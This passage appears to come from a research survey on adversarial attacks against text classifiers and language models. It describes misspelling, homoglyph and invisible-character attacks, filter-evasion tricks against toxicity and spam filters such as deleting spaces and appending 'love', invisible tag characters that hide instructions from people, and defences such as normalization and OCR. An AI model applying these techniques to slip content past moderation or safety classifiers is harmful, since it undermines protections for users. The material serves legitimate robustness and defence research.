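Scoring the words added twenty points in one case and very little in the other three, where it took about two to three times as many queries. It helped most when each word had many possible replacements. A word has even more possible misspellings, which suggests that scoring may matter more for them, but Yoo and colleagues didn't test this.

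*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) describes an even simpler attack that succeeded almost as often as the scored one. It picked a random replacement for one word at a time, kept it if it lowered BERT's confidence in the right label, and went through the text repeatedly. With no limits on meaning or grammar, it succeeded on 98.7% of short film reviews after an average of 16 queries, while ranking the words first succeeded on 99.6% after an average of 154. However, the random attack changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.6% for the ranked attack. Scoring therefore mainly reduced the number of changes, which matters if people have to read the text or the attack has to escape notice.

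Some edits do so much damage that an attacker hardly needs to choose where to put them. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, adding vowel marks without scoring any words lowered the accuracy of some models by as much as 92%.

At the other extreme, an attacker can skip the ranking and test every possible change to every word before making each edit. On the Yelp reviews with WordNet, this greedy search raised the success rate from 55.3% to 63.2%, but it needed 1,480 queries instead of 232. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, compared with linear growth for ranking. Charmer searches for character edits in a similar way.

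### Transfer between models

As DistFlip's results on the Perspective API showed, a misspelling that fools one model may also fool another. Gao and colleagues tested this with four recurrent networks with different structures and word vectors. Texts altered to fool one network lowered the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Fooling the other networks was fairly easy here because all four turned unfamiliar words into UNK, and a word that matters to one model is likely to matter to the rest.

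Li and colleagues attacked their own three models and then submitted the altered texts to outside services and models. These new targets misclassified between 14.5% and 39.5% of the film reviews and between 23% and 54% of the toxic comments. The highest rate for film reviews, 39.5%, was against Microsoft Azure, where a direct attack on the same collection of short reviews succeeded 96.8% of the time.

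The two studies measure transfer differently, and their attacks stop at different points. TextBugger stops as soon as the first model gives a wrong answer, so its text may only just fool that model. DeepWordBug always makes as many edits as it is allowed, so its texts are more heavily altered when they reach the next model. An attacker who plans to transfer a text can also keep editing after the first success, though this makes the text somewhat harder to read.

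Later attacks choose changes meant to transfer to other models. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports a 97.9% success rate on film reviews against SHIELD, a classifier designed to resist text attacks. The paper also uses several models together to build texts, then tests those texts on three large language models, including GPT-3.5.

### Query limits and label-only outputs

A limit on queries slows an attack but rarely prevents it. If a service allows 100 queries a day, computing DeepWordBug's combined score for a 190-word email takes about four days. An attacker could instead prepare texts on a private model and submit only the finished versions, at one query each, though many will fail. A spammer who finds one working misspelling can also reuse it in thousands of messages, which reduces the number of queries needed per message.

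Some researchers now count an attack as successful only if it succeeds within a fixed number of queries, as in *BufferSearch* (2023). Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words worked well on reviews under tight query limits, but slower searches did better with more queries. On short sentence pairs, scoring words wasn't worth the queries it used.

Withholding confidence scores can also hide which words matter. In "The service was terrible", removing "terrible" changes the label, so the attacker can identify the important word from labels alone. But in "The service was terrible and the food awful", the label stays negative whichever single word is removed. All eight words therefore get an importance score of zero, even though "terrible" and "awful" determine the label.

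The attacker can get around this by misspelling every word first and then restoring as many as possible. Suppose that misspelling all eight words makes the label positive. The attacker then restores the words one at a time, misspelling a word again if restoring it brings back the negative label. After nine queries, only "terrible" and "awful" are still misspelled. This is harder on long texts, where the attacker may have to misspell many words before the label changes.

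An attacker who cannot see the target's probabilities can also get them from a substitute model. For tests on systems that detect misinformation, *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes a substitute trained for this purpose, which DeepWordBug and TextBugger could query without limit. Hiding the scores then protects the service only to the extent that misspellings that fool the substitute fail to fool the service.

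### Tests on newer models

DeepWordBug still changes the answers of recent models, though less often than in 2018. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested it on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can take in 8,192 tokens, using data about which long answers people prefer. DeepWordBug changed the model's prediction in 25% of test cases, compared with 15.6% for TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The drop in DeepWordBug's rate since 2018 doesn't prove that newer models resist misspellings better, since judging a long answer is a different task from sorting a short news item, and a few misspelled words make up less of a long text.

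Reruns like this one also differ in detail from the original attacks. *LFQA-HP-1M* and *CAMOUFLAGE* both used TextAttack, a software library with ready-made versions of the attacks. TextAttack's version of TextBugger ranks the words of the whole text and has no sentence filter, so its query counts are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

Readers are more likely to notice the misspellings if they are looking for them. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used DeepWordBug against language models that review scientific papers. People who compared long articles often failed to identify the attacked version, but when they knew about the attack and read carefully, they found the changes 96% of the time.

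Misspellings may still have an advantage over synonyms, because they are less likely to change what the text means. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested Jev, a current decision model, and checked whether the right answer stayed the same after each attack. On one set of texts, TextFooler had a higher success rate than DeepWordBug before this check and a much lower one after it. Jev also sometimes gave different decisions when given the same request twice. This happened less often than successful attacks, but some apparent successes may be due to chance, and an attacker may have to repeat queries before trusting a small difference between two words.

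## How do look-alike and invisible characters fool a model?

Readers who know that a text may contain misspellings can usually find them, but they can't see edits that change the codes a computer stores without changing what it displays. Unicode, the standard that most software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. A font supplies the shape, or glyph, that appears on the screen. The Latin "a" has the code point U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" has U+0430, but most fonts draw them identically. A language model receives only the code points, so replacing one letter with the other changes its input.

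Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this gap to attack language systems without visibly changing the text. Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but when they replaced the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one, it produced "папа" ("father"). They count an edit as imperceptible if software that follows the Unicode standard displays the text exactly as before, or if the average reader using a common font would not notice the change.

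### Four kinds of hidden edit

Boucher and colleagues divide these edits into four classes. The examples come from their attacks, with the names of hidden characters in angle brackets.

| Class | Reader sees | Model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | fool | fo⟨zero-width space⟩ol |
| Homoglyph | paypal | p⟨Cyrillic a⟩yp⟨Cyrillic a⟩l |
| Reordering | 1234 | ⟨right-to-left override⟩4321 |
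| Deletion | are | ak⟨backspace⟩re |

Most invisible characters have legitimate uses. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect in scripts such as Arabic. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, describes an attack with invisible characters and lists 24 that an attacker can use.

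Scammers have long used homoglyphs in web addresses. In July 2000, they used "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", to collect PayPal passwords. When an address mixes alphabets, many browsers now show it in a plain code that exposes the substitution, but this protects only the address bar. Look-alikes also exist within a single script, such as visually similar Chinese characters.

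Reordering attacks use Unicode control characters that set the direction of display. These characters exist so that text can mix scripts that run in different directions, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. Boucher and colleagues stored the sentence "Send money to account 4321" with a right-to-left override before the number. The screen showed 1234, but the French translation gave 4321. The model had translated the stored text correctly, so training it on misspellings would not have prevented the mistake.

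A deletion attack adds a letter and then a backspace to erase it. Software that carries out the backspace shows the word without the extra letter. Terminals usually do this and web pages usually don't, so the attack depends on where people read the text.

### Search method and results

The attacker still has to decide which hidden characters to add and where. Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the same attack to hide evidence from fact-checking systems, identifies the algorithm as differential evolution and gives its goal for a classifier. If $o_y(x')$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$ on the altered text $x'$, the search looks for

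$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{x'}\,o_y(x')\quad\text{with at most }\varepsilon\text{ changes.}$$

Differential evolution keeps a group of candidate solutions, each a list of numbers, which here can stand for the positions and types of the hidden characters. To make a new candidate, the algorithm takes one list, adds a multiple of the difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing candidate. The new candidate replaces the existing one if it scores better. Unlike DeepWordBug and TextBugger, the algorithm doesn't rank the words first, but in *Fact-Saboteurs* it often changed the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs.

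Boucher and colleagues reported that one injection (an invisible character, homoglyph, reordering or deletion) significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and that three were enough to make most models useless. They tested eight models on translation, toxic comment detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Attacks designed to cause any error reduced performance to near zero, and most of those designed to cause a particular wrong output succeeded. The targets included open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face and commercial services from Microsoft and Google. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four types of injection, and most were vulnerable to all four.

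Two of their examples show how much a model's output can change. A toxicity detector scored "You are a coward and a fool" at 96.8%. Adding five letters, each followed by a backspace, reduced the score to 8.2%. Another model was 99.8% confident that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud", and adding five zero-width spaces reduced its confidence to 0.3%. A program that measures edit distance would count each zero-width space as one insertion, the same as a visible typo, although a reader would see no difference.

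Hidden characters can also slow a model down. Boucher and colleagues searched for inputs that took as long as possible to process, known as sponge examples, and at least doubled models' processing time. Extra characters lengthen the input, and a translation model may also produce a longer output. Many such texts could overload a service, though limiting input length would reduce the effect.

Search engines had a similar weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same words with 250 zero-width joiners returned none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. According to *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), the attacker hides the same kind of characters in a web page and in a query. The engine then returns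 the attacker's pages only to people who use that query, which could help spread disinformation.

### VIPER and visible look-alikes

An attacker who accepts some visible change has many more characters to choose from. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER (Visual Perturber), a program that replaces each character of a text with probability $p$, choosing from up to 20 look-alikes. VIPER picks the positions at random, so it needs no queries or other access to the model.

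Eger and colleagues found look-alikes in three ways. First, they drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters as a 24-by-24-pixel image, treated the 576 brightness values as a vector, and took the characters with the closest vectors as neighbours. This method sometimes produces a different letter or number, such as "1" for "i". Second, they took characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter, so "à" (LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE) is a neighbour of "a" (LATIN SMALL LETTER A). Third, they chose one accented form of each English letter by hand, such as "ĉ" for "c".

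Six university employees and students then tried to write down the original sentences. Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of all characters on average, whichever list it used. Recovering 93% would still leave an error in about 30% of five-letter words if the errors were spread evenly. The hand-picked accents hardly affected the readers, who got 75% of those sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, where they made ordinary copying mistakes. The neighbours chosen by image were the hardest to read, partly because they altered digits as well as letters.

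The models did much worse. Eger and colleagues tested four tasks with the neighbours chosen by name:

| Task | Characters replaced | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | 10% | Falls by 40% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 40% | Falls by more than 40% |
| Grouping words into phrases | 40% | Falls further than for parts of speech |
| Detecting toxic comments | 90% | Falls by 30% |

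The largest loss in any test was 82%. The loss for toxic comments was small partly because a classifier that guesses still gets half of a perfect score on the measure used. The hand-picked accents, which people read almost without error, did about as much damage to the models as the harder-to-read characters chosen by name.

Replacing 10% of the characters in toxic comments with VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of the comments. Counting any drop as a success is lenient, since a slightly lower score may not change what a moderator does. But VIPER also makes most of its changes to harmless words. In 55% of the successful attacks, it had altered at least one of 20 common offensive words, so an attacker who altered only such words could probably do better. Replacing more characters also helps the attack, but it makes the text harder to read. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*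 (2022) ran VIPER at 10% for readability and at 40% for a better chance of success.

Eger and colleagues tried several defences. Training on text with 20% of its characters replaced raised the phrase-grouping score by 17 percentage points when half of the test characters were altered. They also gave the model the pixel vectors instead of character vectors learned from text, a step towards models that read images of text. This helped with pronunciation but slightly lowered the scores on the two word-labelling tasks. Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone. For parts of speech, together they recovered about 20 points, compared with 12 for training alone.

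They also replaced every unusual character with the closest-looking English letter or punctuation mark before the model received the text. This reversed almost all the damage from the hand-picked accents and lowered scores only slightly on clean English. For neighbours chosen by name, the combined defence usually did better, but it still left the phrase-grouping score below 60% of its clean value when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters. The replacement rule suits only English. In French, it would turn both "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) into "pecheur".

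### Damage to the tokens

Most hidden edits do their harm in the tokenizer, where, as *Fact-Saboteurs* notes, they produce UNK or the wrong subwords, much as typos do. They also lengthen a byte model's input. A zero-width space takes three bytes in UTF-8, so adding one after every letter of "terrible" lengthens it from 8 bytes to 32. Dilworth (2026), in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, cites a study by Creo and colleagues in which changing only 10% of the characters to homoglyphs altered the tokenization 70% of the time.

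Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, compared many such edits on Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Laya uses a version of ModernBERT, with 421 million parameters and a limit of 512 tokens. The test had 566 items, each with three to twelve options. One task was to judge whether "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." is positive. A language model wrote the items and their labels, so they may be simpler or more uniform than real messages.

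The figures below are for a version of Laya that Khan and P trained on another 2,818 synthetic examples. It answered 87.1% of the unaltered items correctly, and the table gives the share of those items that it no longer answered correctly after each edit.

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
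| Variation selector after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Full-width letters are wide versions of Latin letters, used among Chinese or Japanese characters. A variation selector is an invisible character that specifies a particular form of the character before it. Full-width letters ("ｔｅｒｒｉｂｌｅ") and accents are plainly visible, although Khan and P say that readers can't see any of these edits.

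Across 16 kinds of edit, those that added more tokens generally did more damage (rank correlation 0.96). This fits the idea that broken tokens cause the errors but doesn't prove it, because edits that add many tokens also tend to alter many characters. Some long items may also have exceeded the 512-token limit. But length alone probably doesn't explain the damage, since adding 100 words of harmless text after an item reduced correct answers by only 17%, and adding 300 words reduced them by 16%.

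The figure for the right-to-left override is weak evidence about the reordering attack in *Bad Characters*. Khan and P list the override among the edits that "leave the tokens alone", which suggests that they added the control character without rearranging the stored letters. The attack on the account number did its harm by storing the digits in a different order from the one on the screen.

### Invisible characters in mass phishing

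Phishers use invisible characters to hide words from email filters. According to *Fall of Giants*, the security firm Avanan found in late 2018 that phishers were getting malicious links past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by putting zero-width characters inside them. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) reported a steady rise in the use of soft hyphens, which normally appear only at a line break, and word joiners, which are always invisible. DShield's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes the same trick in subject lines, where it is much rarer.

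A phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in September used a less familiar set, the Unicode tag characters. These are invisible copies of English letters, digits and punctuation, originally meant for labelling the language of a text. Security researchers had made them well known as a way to hide whole instructions from people but not from AI assistants. Microsoft built a rule to detect such instructions in email, but it found phishing about business loans instead. The senders had put a single invisible tag space inside words, as in "fun⟨tag space⟩ding", so that a filter looking for "funding" would find no match.

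On 8 February 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day, it matched more than 1.3 million, most of them from about 150 domains with names such as "yourlocfunding". Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February and almost disappeared at weekends. It dropped sharply after 15 May, although the wider campaign continued without the invisible characters.

Microsoft's other filter layers flagged over 99% of these messages without relying on the tag characters. Those layers include machine-learning classifiers and checks on, for example, the reputation of the sender and links and whether the message imitates a known brand. If the same share applied on the busiest day, they would have missed up to 23,700 messages. The 99% figure is self-reported. Because it covers all the layers together, it doesn't show how often the invisible characters fooled a classifier that relied on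 the text alone. But it does show that an edit that defeats one model may still fail against a system that checks other evidence.

### Cleaning the text first

Microsoft advises removing invisible characters before any filter compares words. This restores a word like "funding" when invisible characters have been inserted into it, but every common way of cleaning text misses some attacks and damages some legitimate writing.

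Unicode normalization converts different encodings of the same text into one form. Its broadest standard form, NFKC, changes full-width letters into ordinary ones, which would undo one of the two most harmful edits in Khan and P's test. NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are separate letters, and it leaves zero-width spaces in place. It can also change the meaning of ordinary text, since it turns "2⁵" into "25".

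A cleaning program can use a table to replace each look-alike character, or homoglyph, with a standard one. If it did this to all text, it would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop", because all three letters look like Latin ones. One of the programs Khan and P tested avoids this by replacing Cyrillic letters only inside Latin words, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic letters, such as "сор" for "cop". Tables also help little with look-alikes in the ordinary English alphabet. "I" and "l" look the same in some fonts, and so do "rn" and "m", but a program can't merge them without ruining normal words.

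Removing control characters works for invisible characters but not for the other attacks that use controls:

| Stored text | Reader sees | After removing the control |
|---|---|---|
| fo⟨zero-width space⟩ol | fool | fool |
| ⟨right-to-left override⟩4321 | 1234 | 4321 |
| ak⟨backspace⟩re | are | akre |

To recover what the reader sees, the program has to apply the control characters, which means rearranging the digits and deleting the extra letter, before it removes them.

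Many languages also need some of these characters. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner between the parts of words such as *mi-ravam* ("I go"), and Sinhala needs the joiner to write the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" correctly. Arabic and Hebrew writers sometimes need direction controls when they include English words. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, so the first version of Microsoft's rule raised false alarms on these emojis. The Welsh flag, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible tags for "gbwls" and an end mark.

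An attacker can exploit these exceptions. Dilworth cites the developer of StegCloak, a tool that hides messages in invisible characters, who found that online platforms blocked most such characters and left only the zero-width joiner and non-joiner usable. Persian and Sinhala writers need these two characters.

Khan and P's results show how much a defense depends on knowing the attacks in advance. Their first cleaning program removed zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes and applied some rules for suspicious sentences. Against twelve Unicode edits it was not designed for, it reduced the average loss of correct answers only from 34.9% to 23.7%. A broader program, written with the list of attacks in mind, applied NFKC and removed all format and control characters, which reduced the loss to 1.5%. The broader program did not change average accuracy on clean text, but this is weak evidence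 that it is safe for other languages, because only 120 of the 566 items were multilingual and a model can often choose between three labels even if some words are damaged. Training Laya on typos, zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes reduced the loss by only 3.7 points.

A filter can also treat hidden characters as a warning instead of repairing the text. Microsoft recommends this for tag characters, which rarely occur in ordinary email apart from the three flags. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the phishers used to send their messages, says it also treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious. This would work badly for the joiners because a great deal of normal Persian would be marked as suspicious.

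Optical character recognition (OCR) is the most direct way to address the gap between character codes and what the reader sees. The program draws the text as an image and reads the letters back from it, so hidden characters disappear and reordered digits come out in the order displayed. Boucher and colleagues suggest this defence, and Microsoft's email filter can use it. OCR takes far more computing than removing characters, and misread letters add errors to clean text. The image must also match what the reader's software displays, which varies for characters such as the backspace. OCR doesn't remove visible changes such as VIPER's accents. An image of "сор" also looks the same as one of "cop", so in a message that mixes Russian and English, the program has to guess the word from its context.

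## What spellings do people invent to get past automated filters?

Researchers wrote programs to find most of the edits described so far, but people also invent spellings by hand to get past filters. Spammers did this long before neural language models existed. A common type of filter in the early 2000s used the words in an email to estimate how likely it was to be spam, and words such as "viagra" and "mortgage" counted heavily against it. Spammers therefore wrote "v1@gra", "v-i-a-g-r-a" or "mort gage", which people could read but the filter had no statistics for.

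### Misspelled spam

Programmers tried to catch these disguises with hand-written patterns, but one pattern generator missed 6 of the 12 disguised words listed in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005). A filter can also learn that "mort" and "gage" are signs of spam, as unknown words in general were in the Enron emails, but a sender can always invent another spelling.

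Lee and Ng instead tried to recover the intended words before the filter processed the message. Their hidden Markov model treats the visible characters $o$ as a distorted version of a hidden sequence $x$, the letters of the words the sender had in mind, and looks for the most probable sequence:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x P(x)\,P(o\mid x).$$

The first factor is higher for words that are common in email, and the second is higher for likely disguises. In "mortg3ge", the "3" may be an equally likely disguise for "a" and "e", but only "mortgage" is in the model's dictionary of 45,475 words. The model can also stay on the same letter to account for an added character, or skip a letter that the sender left out.

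The probability that a sender writes character $o$ for letter $x$ depends on how similar the two are:

$$P(o\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(o,x)\right)}{\sum_{o'}\exp\left(\sum_k\lambda_k f_k(o',x)\right)}.$$

Each $f_k$ measures one kind of similarity, such as whether the characters are identical, look alike or sound alike. Lee and Ng learned the weights $\lambda_k$ from 160 lines of spam that they had decoded by hand. Because the formula uses similarity, the model can decode "<" as "c" even if the training data contains no example of that substitution.

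On new spam, the model restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. A version that only checked whether characters were identical restored 86.7%. Learning which characters spammers insert as padding raised this to 93.1%, and accounting for similarity in appearance and sound added less than one point.

Lee and Ng's totals imply that the model also got about 210 of 3,956 undisguised words (5%) wrong. It processed 240 characters a second, so a 2,400-character email would take ten seconds. According to slides from 2006 on the Virus Bulletin website, this was too slow for corporate spam filters. Lee, Jeong and Choi (2007), in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, later simplified the model by merging many of its states.

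### Banned tags on Instagram

When a keyword is blocked, a whole community may respell it to keep talking. Instagram banned searches for several tags that people used to promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) searched 2.5 million posts from these communities, dating from 2011 to 2014, for altered spellings of 17 restricted tags, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap". They found about 40 variants per tag on average, and the variants became more complex over time.

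Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher around the altered tags. Posts with these tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). These comparisons can't establish the full headline's claim that banning words "makes it worse". The most committed members may have been the ones who learned the new spellings, and they might have posted the same things without a ban.

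There is stronger evidence that the spellings multiplied. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time and moved further from the original. "Anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia", and "anarexyia" is two. Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive language also helps a community set itself apart from outsiders, so some members may have used the spellings to show that they belonged.

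With 40 variants per tag, a list of 17 banned tags would have to grow to almost 700, and it would soon be out of date. Blocking everything within a certain edit distance would catch many new variants but also unrelated words, since "than", "chin" and "tin" are all one edit from "thin". Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable and showing people who select them links to organisations that offer help, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box.

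### Testing toxicity filters

Machine-learning filters don't depend on a fixed list of words, but early ones still relied heavily on the spelling of a few insults. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine sample phrases from Perspective's website. Adding dots or spaces, doubling letters or swapping them lowered toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%.

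The edits to the nine phrases came from trial and error. Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, and it gave most misspelled or meaningless words a score of 34%. The phrases therefore show how far a persistent user could lower a score, not what a typical typo would do. An edit that worked in one phrase often worked in others, so a user could build a dictionary of effective spellings.

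Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases that contained the same insults. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" scored 84%. Spelling correction therefore helps such a filter detect disguised insults, but it also restores the false alarms those insults cause in harmless phrases. Hosseini and colleagues also suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get a comment past the filter, which would slow down trial and error.

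A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, resubmitted the same edited phrases and found that most of the old tricks had stopped working. They then tried a new one, deleting all the spaces and adding "love" at the end. The table gives the toxicity scores for four of the nine phrases.

| Edit in 2017 | Original phrase, 2017 | Edited phrase, 2017 | Same edit, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
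|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 84% | 20% | 94% | 35% |
| st.upid | 86% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
| stuipd | 89% | 17% | 82% | 35% |
| S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 78% | 35% |

The average score for the nine phrases with the 2017 edits rose from 14% to 72%. Because these phrases had already been public for a year, the improvement doesn't show how well the updated service handled other misspellings. The new trick lowered every phrase's score to below 40%, the range Perspective labels "unlikely to be considered toxic".

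Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers. Two took short runs of characters as input, and five took words. The results below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its "hate" labels that are correct.

| Model | Unaltered | Swapped letters | Numbers for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added |
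|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Words, recurrent network | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Removing the spaces from a post makes a word model read it as a single unknown token (UNK). The model's classification then depends on whether UNK was more common in hateful or harmless training posts, and adding the word "love" pushes it towards "harmless". Removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered the scores of all five word models to 0.01 or less. The character models still scored 0.52 and 0.55, because most of the letter sequences within words were unchanged.

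Training on altered posts recovered much of the performance lost to typos, but did almost nothing for word models when the spaces were missing. Gröndahl and colleagues found a simpler remedy for character models, which scored 0.72 to 0.74 whether or not the attacker had removed the spaces, once spaces were removed from all training and test posts. They admit that text without spaces is harder to read, but argue that a determined sender would accept this. Subword models don't have this particular weakness of word models, because they rarely produce UNK.

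Later assessments of Perspective are mixed. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reported that Perspective had improved greatly since 2017. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language after another model update in 2022, though its benchmark focuses on meaning more than spelling.

### Spellings from real comments

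Rules such as "add a dot" or "swap two letters" cover only some of what people write. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. People repeated letters ("dirrrty"), added hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and used capitals to insult a group ("democRATs"). Their program, ANTHRO, finds these variants and uses them in attacks.

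ANTHRO first groups words by sound, using a modified version of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns similar consonants into the same digit, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter and keeps more than one letter at the start. With two letters kept, "democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263.

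Words with the same code can still have different meanings, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance. For a word $w$, its list of variants is

$$G_k^d(w)=\{v:\; S(v,k)=S(w,k),\ \mathrm{Lev}(v,w)\leq d\},$$

where $S(w,k)$ is the sound code with the first $k+1$ letters kept and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the edit distance. "Dirrrty" has the same code as "dirty" but is two insertions away, so it is on the list only if $d$ is at least 2. In the tests, both $k$ and $d$ were 1. The attack then proceeds like TextBugger, but it chooses its replacements from this list.

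Le and colleagues tested the attack on toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The table averages the success rates over the three datasets. For "cleaned" text, the defender replaced accented letters and homoglyphs with ordinary letters and then ran a neural spelling corrector.

| Attack | BERT | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
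| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

ANTHRO alone did worse than TextBugger on BERT but better on RoBERTa, a related model from Facebook. Capitals explain much of the difference. This version of BERT converts everything to lower case, which makes "democRATs" identical to "democrats", while RoBERTa treats them as different strings. DeepWordBug collapsed after cleaning because the version in this test relied on homoglyphs, which the cleaning program replaced.

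The collected spellings look more natural than those made by rules. Of ANTHRO's variants of five common swear words, 82% had been used by at least 50 people on Reddit, compared with 52% of TextBugger's and none of DeepWordBug's. This comparison favors ANTHRO, because it takes its variants from sources similar to Reddit.

Le and colleagues also showed crowd workers and professional annotators pairs of altered texts, one from each of the two best attacks, ANTHRO and TextBugger. The participants more often chose ANTHRO's text as closer to the original meaning and more likely to be written by a person. TextBugger had, for example, changed "dumb" to "dub" and "garbage" to "garage". The participants only compared the two texts, so the test doesn't show how often a moderator would accept either as natural.

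The choice of spelling also mattered greatly in the attack on Perspective. When Le and colleagues replaced half of the words in toxic comments with random human-written variants, Perspective's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.82. When the combined attack chose the variants, the score fell to 0.12. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but all 200 comments were toxic, so it was probably the share that Perspective recognised as toxic.

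Training BERT on variants from a separate collection of news comments lowered ANTHRO's success rate to between 30 and 41%. Against a model that used only the sound codes, ANTHRO's success rate was even lower, at 2 to 15%, but the combined attack beat that model easily because many of TextBugger's edits change how a word sounds.

### Algospeak and current language models

Algospeak is wording that people alter so that others still understand it but automated moderation doesn't detect it. It includes misspellings, such as "seggs" for "sex", as well as abbreviations, emojis and code words. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested how well seven language models handle it, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast.

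They wrote 20 short sentences containing false claims about COVID-19, then used seven methods to alter up to about half of the words in each, producing 700 texts. The models had to judge whether each text contained misinformation and, in a separate test, reconstruct the altered words.

Character substitutions such as "@" for "a" rarely evaded detection. With five altered words in a sentence, six of the seven models still detected most of the false claims. Spellings that imitate the sound, such as "Kovit" for "Covid", also had little effect on most models. Fillies and colleagues expected this because the substitutions are well known and the sound-alikes resemble ordinary spelling mistakes.

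Code words were far more effective. For six of the models, an estimated 1.7 to 2.7 code words per sentence were enough to hide half the false claims. But they also hid the meaning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, correctly reconstructed a single code word only about 40% of the time. Fillies and colleagues didn't test human readers, who might do better if they already knew the code.

Models may also be less resistant to misspellings than these results suggest. The sentences repeated well-known claims, such as the claim that masks deprive the brain of oxygen, so a model could recognise a claim from a few intact words. The writers also didn't revise a text after a model had detected it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did allow repeated rewriting of Chinese posts. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% got past seven leading language models while remaining readable, as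 judged by a language model. These rewrites mixed altered spellings with metaphors and slang, so the figure doesn't show how much spelling alone contributed.

### Fraud, harassment and censorship

Fillies and colleagues point out that altered language works only if writer and reader share enough background to decode it. Scammers usually write to strangers, so their disguises have to be obvious, like the split words in the 2026 phishing campaign. Someone who wants to insult a stranger also needs an obvious disguise. Current models decode these obvious spellings best. A close community can switch to code words its members already know, which makes it harder to moderate.

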